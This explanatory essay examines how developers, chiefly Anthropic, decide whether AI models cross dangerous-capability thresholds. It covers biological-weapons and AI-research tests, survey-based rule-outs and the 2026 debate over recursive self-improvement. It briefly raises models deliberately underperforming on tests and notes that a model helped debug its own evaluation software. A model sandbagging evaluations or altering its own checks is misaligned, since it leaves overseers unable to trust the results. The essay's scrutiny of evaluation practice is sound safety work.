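CB-2 is Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic explains that the model would have to enable a well-resourced team to complete the whole project, from design to deployment, without one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. In practice, this means several conditions must all be met, because a team that can't complete one essential stage can't complete the project.

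In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 did not cross CB-2, even though it had done well on two tests of relevant skills. In one, it had to predict the properties of RNA sequences and design new ones, and on average it did better than three quarters of the 57 human specialists who had taken the test. In the other, it had to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly, and it matched or beat the company's stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, under every set of conditions. Anthropic calls each test "necessary but insufficient" as an early sign of the ability to do this kind of design work. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model has crossed the threshold, though a low score would be a reason to think it hasn't.

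Anthropic relied instead on a small trial of a complete project. A model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a campaign to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 tried once and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. In one attempt, it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced nothing and stopped responding for the last eight hours. Both times, it got stuck checking its own work.

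Three attempts are very little evidence. If the two models were equally good and exactly one attempt succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 attempt. The trial also used an early version of Opus 5, and better instructions or a little more training might fix its habit of excessive checking. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't run these experiments at scale, but it did see related problems elsewhere. When it gave the models graded examples of earlier attempts at the RNA test and more time to improve on them, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on all but one measure.

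The trial also differed from CB-2 in that the models worked alone, while the threshold concerns a well-resourced team that uses a model. A competent project manager could have noticed after an hour that Opus 5 was stuck and told it to move on. The trial is more relevant if strategic judgement is part of the scarce expertise that the model has to replace, as Anthropic says it is. But a team might have good judgement about how to run a project and still lack the specialist's knowledge of biology.

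Completing the project wouldn't have shown that Opus 5 had crossed CB-2 either. Mythos 5 delivered everything the project asked for, yet Anthropic's conclusion depends on Mythos 5 also being below the threshold, because Anthropic used the trial to argue that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5. The trial gives some reason to think Opus 5 is further from CB-2 than Mythos 5 is, but it doesn't show how far either model is from the threshold.

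## What does "we cannot rule it out" tell the reader?

"We cannot rule it out" means that the developer has not proved that the model lacks a dangerous capability. The model may be very capable, the tests may be weak, or the developer may want stronger proof than any test can give, and the phrase doesn't show which of these applies.

### Rule-out and rule-in tests

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, sorts its tests into two groups. Rule-out tests check for skills that any model past the threshold should have, so a model that does badly on one is probably below the threshold. A model that does well may still be below it, but the test can no longer show that. Rule-in tests are harder and look for positive evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, but neither kind of test is conclusive on its own.

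For two long virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling the capability out, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and anything between them as a reason to run more tests. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one task and 90% on the other.

A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability only if testers tried hard to make it succeed. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers, requires the model to fail a task that seems necessary for the capability, even when testers work as hard as an attacker who had the model's full weights and code. Testers might retrain it on harmful tasks, give it better tools, or run several copies together. A developer that can't produce such evidence must add safeguards or halt, just as it would if the model had the capability.

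Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers often forget how little it proves when a model fails a test. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that several treat what a model did in a test as everything it can do. For instance, Google DeepMind describes safeguards for models that "pose" risks of severe harm, where Collman and his co-authors would write "we assess to pose". They also warn that a highly capable model might deliberately do badly on a test.

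Anthropic guards against missing a capability by counting the best score that any version of a model achieved. It ran each of its tests of automated research 30 times and usually reported the best result. A model that succeeds on only 5% of attempts has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30. This is a sensible way to avoid clearing a dangerous model, but more harmless models will also pass the test, so passing is weaker evidence of danger.

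### One phrase, several probabilities

Bayes' rule combines a test result with what people believed beforehand. Suppose a test flags 95% of the models that have crossed a threshold and 40% of those that haven't, and the developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has crossed. Among 1,000 such models, 300 would have crossed the threshold, and the test would flag 285 of them. It would also flag 280 of the 700 that hadn't crossed. So 285 of the 565 flagged models, or about 50%, would have crossed the threshold.

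If the developer had started with a 5% estimate, only 50 of the 1,000 models would be past the threshold. The test would flag about 48 of those and 380 of the others, so a flagged model would have about an 11% chance of being past the threshold.

| Chance of a crossing before the test | If the test flags the model | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 11% | 0.4% |

A clear result from the test is much stronger evidence than a flag. It divides the odds that the model has crossed the threshold by 12, while a flag multiplies them by about 2.4.

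A developer also has to decide how small the chance of a crossing must be before it says it has ruled one out. If the chance must be below 1%, the developer can't rule out a crossing in three of the four cases in the table, including one where the test didn't flag the model. The chance in those three cases ranges from 3.4% to 50%. If the chance only has to be below 5%, the developer can rule out a crossing whenever the test doesn't flag the model.

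Tests also become less informative as models improve. If a test is so easy that it flags 95% of models both above and below the threshold, a flag doesn't change the probability that a model is above it. Adding more tests may not help much. Two flags from independent tests like the one described earlier would raise that probability from 5% to 23%, but if both tests mostly measure programming skill, the second flag adds little evidence.

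Readers could make this calculation themselves if developers published their estimates, but Collman and colleagues found that none of the five frameworks provides for estimating any probabilities. They want developers to publish a number, even if it is a guess, and revise it as they learn more.

### Early-warning thresholds and margins

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by setting an early-warning threshold, a test result that a model should reach before it reaches the capability threshold. METR recommends publishing two scores for each danger. The first is the score below which the developer is confident that a model hasn't crossed the capability threshold. The second is the developer's best estimate of what a model that had crossed it would score. The gap between the two is a safety margin. A model that scores in this gap may be well below the capability threshold, even though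 its developer can't rule out that it has crossed.

The invented developer from earlier, whose threshold was a time horizon of 32 hours, could work out its margin from three possible errors. Its estimate of a model's time horizon may be too low by a factor of 2.7. Better supporting software might later raise the time horizon by half. And if it tests every four months, a new model could have twice the time horizon by the next test. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about eight, so the developer would set its early-warning threshold at four hours. That is cautious, because all three errors are unlikely to be that large at once. If the time horizon doubled every four months, the developer's models would take about a year to get from the early warning to the threshold itself, and throughout that year it could truthfully say that its best model had reached the early-warning threshold.

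After Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer, its policy required "an affirmative case for why the Capability Threshold is sufficiently far away", as Collman and colleagues quote it. Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, so a model could be below it and still fail this requirement.

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 did define "close" for one test, in which a model has to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also get past DNA screening. A model reached the test's threshold if it could do both for at least one virus, against several screening methods. It was close if it could get past at least one method and met most of the criteria for assembly. Three months later, Anthropic replaced these definitions with a "low-concern" and a "high-concern" threshold. Either version is easier to check than a general statement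 that a model is close to helping with biological weapons, though it covers only one step in making them.

Google DeepMind calls its early warnings alert thresholds. It considers a model that hasn't reached one to have an acceptable "safety buffer", according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind stated that the model had not reached the critical capability level, that it was more capable at cybersecurity than Gemini 3 Pro, and that existing safeguards remained in place, as ConductAtlas records.

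Google DeepMind made two separate claims, that the model had reached the alert threshold and that it was below the critical level. With the first, the company acknowledged that it could no longer rely on the alert test to show an acceptable buffer. The company did not say how likely the model was to cross the critical level or when it might do so. The second claim was a rule-out, and it needed other evidence because the alert test can't clear a model that has passed the alert threshold.

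The alert also concerned only cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists three other fields (weapons, machine learning research and harmful manipulation), and a model can reach an alert in one field without being near a threshold in the others. An alert differs from reaching one of Google DeepMind's lower "tracked" levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* states that reaching a tracked level triggers its own assessment and safeguards.

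### Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary designation

A developer that can't rule out that its model has crossed a threshold may decide to act as if it had. This is a precautionary designation, and it can make sense even if a crossing is unlikely. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the model had crossed. They are worth paying for whenever the chance of a crossing is above 1%. The developer would therefore add them whether it put the chance at 11% or 50%, and a reader who saw only the designation couldn't tell which estimate the developer had made.

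In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed this threshold, but could not clearly rule it out. It called applying the safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action".

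Anthropic did rule out that Opus 4 needed the stronger ASL-4 safeguards, and that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, needed ASL-3. Opus 4 had done better than earlier models on tasks about acquiring viruses, and experts who tried to misuse it found its behaviour more concerning. Several outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. So "cannot rule out" was informative in this case, because Anthropic had been able to rule out the same danger for a similar model.

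### How Anthropic ruled out AI R&D-4

Six months later, Anthropic was having trouble ruling out the next thresholds up. A model would cross the first, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. (The company has since replaced this threshold with one based partly on the pace of AI progress.) The second, CBRN-4, concerned substantial help to a weapons programme run by a state with moderate resources. Anthropic concluded that neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 had crossed either threshold, but the evidence for this had become weaker.

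| Evidence | Mark | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a set of AI research tasks | Below 0.6 rules out AI R&D-4 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Best speedup of a piece of AI software | 300 times is about 40 hours of expert work | 252 times | 427 times |
| Staff who finally judged that it met AI R&D-4 | See below | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |
| Computational biology tasks above the rule-out mark | Six tasks in all | 3 | 6 |
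| Critical errors per virus protocol, out of 18 | Below 4.5, later below 1.8, would be a warning | 5.8 | 6.6 |

Both models had roughly reached the benchmark scores that Anthropic had set for ruling out AI R&D-4. The company could no longer argue that the models lacked the basic skills, so it argued that a researcher must also keep a project on course for weeks, work with colleagues and notice when a plan has stopped making sense. That is a fair argument because the threshold describes a whole job, but Anthropic had no automated test of these abilities and relied largely on asking its staff.

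Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff to test Opus 4.5, mostly from among the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. None thought it had crossed the threshold, though two described it as a near-complete replacement for a junior researcher, with significant caveats. To rule out the threshold, Anthropic had required in advance that fewer than half the participants believe the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job, and that their median estimate of its productivity boost be below a factor of three.

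Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this mark was far too lenient. Even if eight of the 18 had said that the model could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic could still have ruled out that it had crossed the threshold. He argued that if even a quarter of the staff said so, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could. He wanted a lower mark, participants who had used the model for at least a week or two, test tasks that take people a week or more, and the exact wording of the survey questions.

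Greenblatt still agreed with Anthropic's verdict. He thought the model was very likely below the threshold, but largely because of other evidence, such as METR's measurements and the fairly smooth progress from earlier models. He would have been much less sure from the system card alone. In terms of the Bayes example, he started with a low probability and the card didn't raise it much. A reader without his background knowledge might have started with a higher probability and found little in the card to lower it.

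For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 staff, including people who weren't heavy users, because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that people with less experience may know less about what the model can do. It asked whether, with three months of improvements to tools and supporting software, the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher. This time, it did not decide in advance what survey result would rule that out.

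Anthropic emphasised the result of 0 of 16, but five of the 16 had at first answered differently. Three thought such a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Several of the five had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five, and each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

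It was reasonable to check surprising answers, but Anthropic describes no similar check on the 11 people who said no, so nobody would have found out if any of them had misunderstood the question in the other direction. Employees may also feel some pressure to reconsider when their company asks about an inconvenient answer. The first result, 5 of 16, and the final one, 0 of 16, are probably best read as the two ends of a range. Even if all 16 people in a random sample had said no from the start, that would be compatible with about 17% of all staff thinking that the model met the threshold.

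Anthropic had better evidence in its records of how its staff used the model. In those records, Opus 4.6 failed to complete a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This is close to what METR asks for, which is evidence that the model lacks a necessary skill, although METR would also want to know that the model still failed after a serious effort to help it succeed. Anthropic didn't publish the number of these tasks or describe them in detail.

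The company called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model", placed the model in a "gray zone", and thought it highly likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold. In November it had written that models with highly effective supporting software "may not be very far away" from AI R&D-4, and in February that they "may be close". Both statements are about what better elicitation could achieve. The strongest example was the software speedup in the table, where Opus 4.6 reached 427 times with experimental supporting software but only 190 times with the standard version. This shows that supporting software can matter a great deal on a well-defined task, but it is weaker evidence that software could supply the judgement that staff found missing.

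Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that ran the model's own tests and to analyse the results. It didn't think this had created a significant risk, partly because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals of its own. But a rule-out can't be more reliable than the tests behind it, and staff who are short of time may accept changes to those tests that they don't fully understand.

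### The weaker case on CBRN-4

CBRN-4 was harder to rule out in one respect, because Anthropic knew less about the threshold, and better test scores can't remove that kind of doubt. The company said it had limited access to information about state weapons programmes, and so a limited understanding of which abilities would help them.

For Opus 4.5, the most important evidence was a trial in which experts with doctorates wrote out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat it as an important warning if the group using the model scored more than twice as high as a control group with only the internet, or made fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18. The group using Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's score. An average of about 0.678 would have been double. Greenblatt pointed out how close this was and questioned how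 much confidence the trial deserved.

Anthropic anticipated part of this objection. It described its marks as highly conservative, because a single critical error would probably make the whole protocol fail, and writing a protocol may have little to do with carrying it out in a laboratory. A model could therefore pass the mark and still be well short of CBRN-4. But then falling just below the mark was also weak evidence of how far a model was from the threshold.

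By February, after consulting experts, Anthropic had lowered the warning threshold for critical errors from fewer than 4.5 to fewer than 1.8, which made it harder for a model to trigger the warning. The change fits the view that one error is enough to ruin a protocol, and it didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 errors. However, Anthropic's new description of the trial left out the other threshold, twice the control group's score, which Opus 4.5 had almost reached. It also didn't give the ratio of the two groups' scores for Opus 4.6.

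Opus 4.6's users scored slightly worse than Opus 4.5's, but they had three days instead of four, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer model was less helpful. Anthropic also revised the average score for Opus 4.5 from 0.668 to 0.61, and the number of critical errors from 5.8 to 5.6, without explaining why. The revisions are small, but the original score was only 0.01 short of the mark.

A second trial tested creative work in biology. Twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to design new procedures, and those with access to a model scored about twice as high as those without. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a significant difference would count as a warning only if some participants also fully succeeded. The expert graders didn't generally consider any plan highly creative or likely to work, so Anthropic counted the trial as evidence that the model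 was below CBRN-4.

The automated tests no longer helped to rule out the dangerous capability. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the rule-out mark on all six computational biology tasks, and it scored 60% on a set of creative biology questions on which PhD biologists had scored 14%. It was only a little better than Opus 4.5 on some of these tests, but Anthropic refused to treat such comparisons as a strong rule-out on the creative questions because of what it called a "frog-boiling effect", in which small gains can add up unnoticed.

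### Meeting the higher standard anyway

Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold would need ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Opus 4.5 already had the security. In the model's system card, Anthropic promised to write that case, which it calls a sabotage risk report, for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It expected that its tests for the threshold would then no longer be "load-bearing", because it would comply with its policy whether or not a model had crossed the threshold.

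Opus 4.6 was the first test of this promise. When Anthropic released the model, it said it had prepared the report and would publish it shortly. If the report was sound, it mattered little whether the five staff members who changed their answers had been right the first time. As an alternative, Greenblatt had suggested it would be fairly reasonable for a company to admit that good evaluations were too difficult, that it was making its best guess, and that outsiders should no longer take much assurance from its tests.

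Meeting the higher standard works well if it takes little additional work. AI R&D-4 required one extra document, since the security was already in place. CBRN-4 would have required ASL-4 safeguards, and Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 did not warrant them. The model's safeguards therefore still depended on Anthropic's judgment about biology, even though the company said it had ruled out the threshold less clearly than it would like.

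The approach also makes the conclusion depend on the report's argument about safeguards. A weak argument can lead a developer to wrongly clear a dangerous model, just as a weak test can. But outsiders can examine a written argument more easily than the impressions of 16 employees.

### When "treated as crossed" never becomes a finding

Anthropic called the safeguards on Opus 4 provisional and said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. More than a year later, the company still found it hard to say whether the much stronger Opus 5 had passed its threshold for known weapons.

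Developers have a good case for leaving such questions open. Trials with novices are slow and expensive. A result that confirmed the designation wouldn't change the safeguards, and one that overturned it would soon be out of date because the developer would release a stronger model. If no plausible result would change what the developer does with a model, testing for the next threshold may be a better use of the money.

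But the result would also be useful for other models. The calculation in the Bayes example depended on knowing that the test flagged 40% of the models that were below the line. Estimating that figure requires establishing which flagged models really were below the line. A developer that designates ten flagged models as a precaution, and never investigates any of them, can't tell whether its test raises false alarms rarely or most of the time, so it will be no better at interpreting the next flag.

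A government deciding how much to spend on screening DNA orders would want to know whether novices can now make a weapon with a model's help. A precautionary designation shows that a company thought the possibility worth guarding against, which is useful but much less than the government needs. After several such designations, the public may also take little notice when a model really has crossed the threshold, because the company will describe it in the same words and give it the same safeguards.

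A thorough study of one designated model would help with both problems, because developers could then compare later models with one whose real effects they knew. Such a study is easier in some fields than in others. OpenAI could reach a finding on Astra's cyber abilities within weeks because its experts could watch the model break into real software. Even a good study of biological weapons would have to rely on proxy evaluations, and experts would still have to judge how much the results showed about real weapons work.

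## Does putting a number in the threshold settle the matter?

A number removes one kind of doubt from a threshold, because people can check whether a measured speedup is at least twofold without arguing about whether it is "significant". Anthropic's threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research contains such a number, and by November 2026 three estimates of the company's speedup were within 6% of that number. People who had seen those estimates still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, partly because of the wording around the number.

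### The wording in force since July 2026

Besides the condition about replacing Anthropic's whole research staff, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a condition about "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. It sets four requirements:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities".
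2. The rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed, in each case without significant help from AI in the research.
3. It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity.
4. Continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

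The policy defines a doubled rate as two years of progress at the earlier pace made in one year. In its example, a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold, because two ordinary years multiply to 9 × 9.

Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. This could begin long before AI replaces every researcher. In May, METR (2026) criticised the argument in Anthropic's February risk report, partly for overlooking substantial acceleration short of full automation.

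### What Anthropic and METR reported

In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling and judged that the model was not close to substituting for its researchers. In its August risk report, it wrote that leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold speedup. It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025, but thought its models had since been a key factor in maintaining that pace.

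METR later reviewed that part of the report with access to the unredacted version. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, a year of work produces about 11 days less than two years of progress at the earlier pace. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

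The published estimates of the speedup rose during the autumn. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was 1.5 or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

In the prospectus it filed on October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it had limited ability to measure or forecast the acceleration, and that much of its evidence was "derived from lagging indicators", as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*. Benchmark scores are a lagging indicator because they arrive after the research that produced them. In an amendment on November 2, Anthropic added that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It also stated in the amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

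METR published its own investigation on November 5. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with employees. They found that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

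METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR called this figure very uncertain too. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as Anthropic automates more of its research.

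Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and denied a few of its data requests. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

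On November 9, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.88, with a 95% interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic had previously reported a one-time jump in capability, but now thought that a lasting change in the rate of progress fitted the scores better. It still judged that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it.

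### The chance that the rate had doubled

METR's interval implies a probability of roughly 37% to 40% that the rate on the index had at least doubled. The log-normal calculation from the earlier time-horizon example puts the threshold of 2 about a third of a standard error above the estimate of 1.9, and about 37% of a bell curve lies above that point. The interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, so using only the upper part gives 40%.

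The 40% figure depends on where the curve is centred. Centring it on the logarithmic midpoint of METR's interval, about 2.05, gives a 56% chance of a doubling. The Mythos 5.2 figures allow a small check on the two ways of centring the curve, because Anthropic refitted its trend 100 times and got a factor of at least 2 in 32 of them. A curve centred on Anthropic's estimate of 1.88 would predict about 25, while one centred on the midpoint of Anthropic's interval would predict 32. The match may be a coincidence, and METR may have calculated its interval differently, but 40% could be somewhat low.

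Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had criticised Anthropic's earlier tests, expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone who started from that forecast should consider a doubling less likely than they would from the index alone.

Even if people agreed on the probability of a doubling, they could still disagree about whether Anthropic had "observed" one, because the policy doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. If a doubling only has to be more likely than not, 56% is enough but 40% is too low. If Anthropic must treat the threshold as met unless it can rule out a doubling, either figure is more than enough.

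Mowshowitz argues for the stricter standard. He writes that with 32 of 100 fits at or above 2, Anthropic can't rule out that the threshold has been met, so it must treat Mythos 5.2 as having reached it. He is right that the figures don't rule it out. But under the current policy, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that one of the two conditions holds. The 2024 version was closer to what he wants because it required an argument that models were sufficiently far below each threshold.

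### Twice as fast as what?

The choice of baseline can change the result by more than the gap between 1.9 and 2. METR's baseline began in March 2024. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI believes a faster trend started in early 2024. A baseline that included the slower years before then would make the recent speedup look larger. Anthropic's wording rules out such a baseline because it requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress, not with an average.

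The same wording could also raise the baseline. Anthropic believed that something other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025. If that period lasted long enough to count as extended progress without significant AI contributions, its rate becomes the baseline. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, for example, the speedup falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

"Extended" means at least three model generations, but the policy doesn't define a generation. METR's report covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. These could be three generations or three versions of a single generation.

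Anthropic must also compare the current rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, which is higher than the old rate if other causes have also sped up progress. If METR is right that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the other 20% alone would have raised the rate to about 1.18 times the old one. The current rate, at 1.9 times the old one, is about 1.6 times that. For AI to double the rate on this comparison, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate. Based on METR's interval, the chance of that is below 5%, if the 80% is exact.

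A reader could instead take "the rate we'd expect" to mean the rate Anthropic would have forecast from the earlier trend. On that reading, the comparison again gives about 1.9. So two people could accept all of METR's estimates, yet one could put the chance that the rate had doubled at around 40% and the other below 5%, depending on how they read a few words.

Requiring both comparisons excludes the case that Anthropic ruled out in its July revision, where AI only keeps progress from slowing down. In that case, progress could be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before.

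### Measured how, and over what period?

The policy refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities" without naming an index. Its worked example measures progress by computing power and algorithmic efficiency, while Anthropic and METR's published estimates use benchmark scores. The two measures agree about a doubling only if scores rise by the same amount each time computing power and efficiency together grow by a given factor. If scores rise faster than that at the top of the index, a doubling could appear in the scores but not in computing power and efficiency.

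The result also depends on the length of the period measured. Suppose scores normally rise by one point a month, and a single breakthrough adds six points at once without changing that monthly rate. Over six months that include the breakthrough, scores rise by 12 points instead of six, which is a doubling. Over a year that includes it, they rise by 18 instead of 12, or 1.5 times the usual amount. The three-generation minimum applies to the earlier progress used as a baseline, and the policy sets no minimum period for the new, faster rate.

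This is why it matters whether Anthropic's recent progress was a jump or a change in slope. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation much harder to defend.

A long measurement can have the opposite problem of hiding a recent change. If Anthropic's speedup had grown steadily from 1 in October 2025 to 2.8 in October 2026, the average for the year would be 1.9, but the company would have been working at more than double the old rate since about May. METR did find that AI's contribution had grown over time. The public figures don't show how fast the company was moving in October, and the policy doesn't make clear whether that rate or the yearly average counts.

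### What counts as attributable to AI?

The third requirement is easier to meet than the second. Anthropic only has to show that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. Almost anyone would call an 80% share substantial, and 40% might count too.

A speedup that one thing started and another sustained is more debatable. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that other causes, such as a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough, may have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. That explanation is compatible with Anthropic's August report. Such a speedup probably meets the requirement, because the threshold is about whether the trend will reinforce itself, and a cause that is still operating matters more for that than one that has ended. But the reasoning behind METR's 80% is mostly redacted, so outsiders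 have to take it on trust.

Some better-known figures are poor evidence about this threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output is different from doubling the rate of progress, as Anthropic notes in its policy.

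### Cotra's argument that Anthropic had already crossed

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and didn't see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published on November 6, 2026, she concluded that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Her reasons were that progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast for a year and that AI was probably the main reason it was still faster, which she took to be the policy's two conditions.

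She then worked out how much AI must be helping individual researchers:

1. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. If growth in computing power doesn't speed up, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain. In the policy's own example, yearly algorithmic gains would have to rise from threefold to 27-fold, which is three times the rate.
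2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the speedup in the work has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms. This gives a range of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more help. Cotra therefore puts the current figure at perhaps 10.

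In the same model, doubling researchers' output would make algorithms improve only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). Because the policy splits progress equally between algorithms and computing power, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the average from informal Slack polls at Anthropic, where employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. But METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little effort and an individual gain doesn't translate directly into a gain for the company. Cotra's calculation also assumes that progress has doubled and works out what that would imply, so it can't serve as separate evidence of a doubling. She thinks a doubling would be so serious because, if the acceleration continues to compound, a naive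 extrapolation leads to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, within a year.

Her conclusion about the threshold depends on treating "about twice" as "double". That is reasonable because 2 is near the middle of METR's overall estimate, though the index figure of 1.9 supports a doubling somewhat less. Her short summary of the threshold also includes only the comparison with the fastest earlier progress. It omits the comparison with the rate expected without AI, where METR's figures may fall well short.

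### Is expecting a doubling enough?

Anthropic reached the same verdict as Cotra four days later, although she thought the doubling had probably happened and the company only expected it to. The policy allows either basis, but it doesn't specify how soon the expected doubling must come or how confident the company must be. A developer that expected progress to double in 2030 would meet the threshold today if it were read literally. Anthropic presumably has a much shorter period in mind, but its filing doesn't give one. The filing also doesn't identify the future models or how much acceleration the company expects from them.

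The word "expect" makes the earlier statement to investors hard to interpret. If Anthropic had already expected to observe a doubling soon, it would already have met the threshold. So "may imminently meet" can only have meant that the company thought a doubling was possible but didn't yet expect one, or that it was still deciding. Anthropic could then move from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days by revising a forecast, without any model becoming more capable.

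Including expectations is sensible because the measurements lag behind the research. If Anthropic waited for benchmark scores to show a doubling, it would start its stronger precautions months late. However, readers can't test the determination against published results, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report.

It is also unclear which models the determination covers. The acceleration condition is about the pace of progress across a series of models, but the policy uses the same threshold to classify individual models as "highly capable". If Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted risk report on such a model, it must have an outside reviewer examine the full version. Anthropic has determined that the company met the threshold and that Mythos 5.2 did not. It told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

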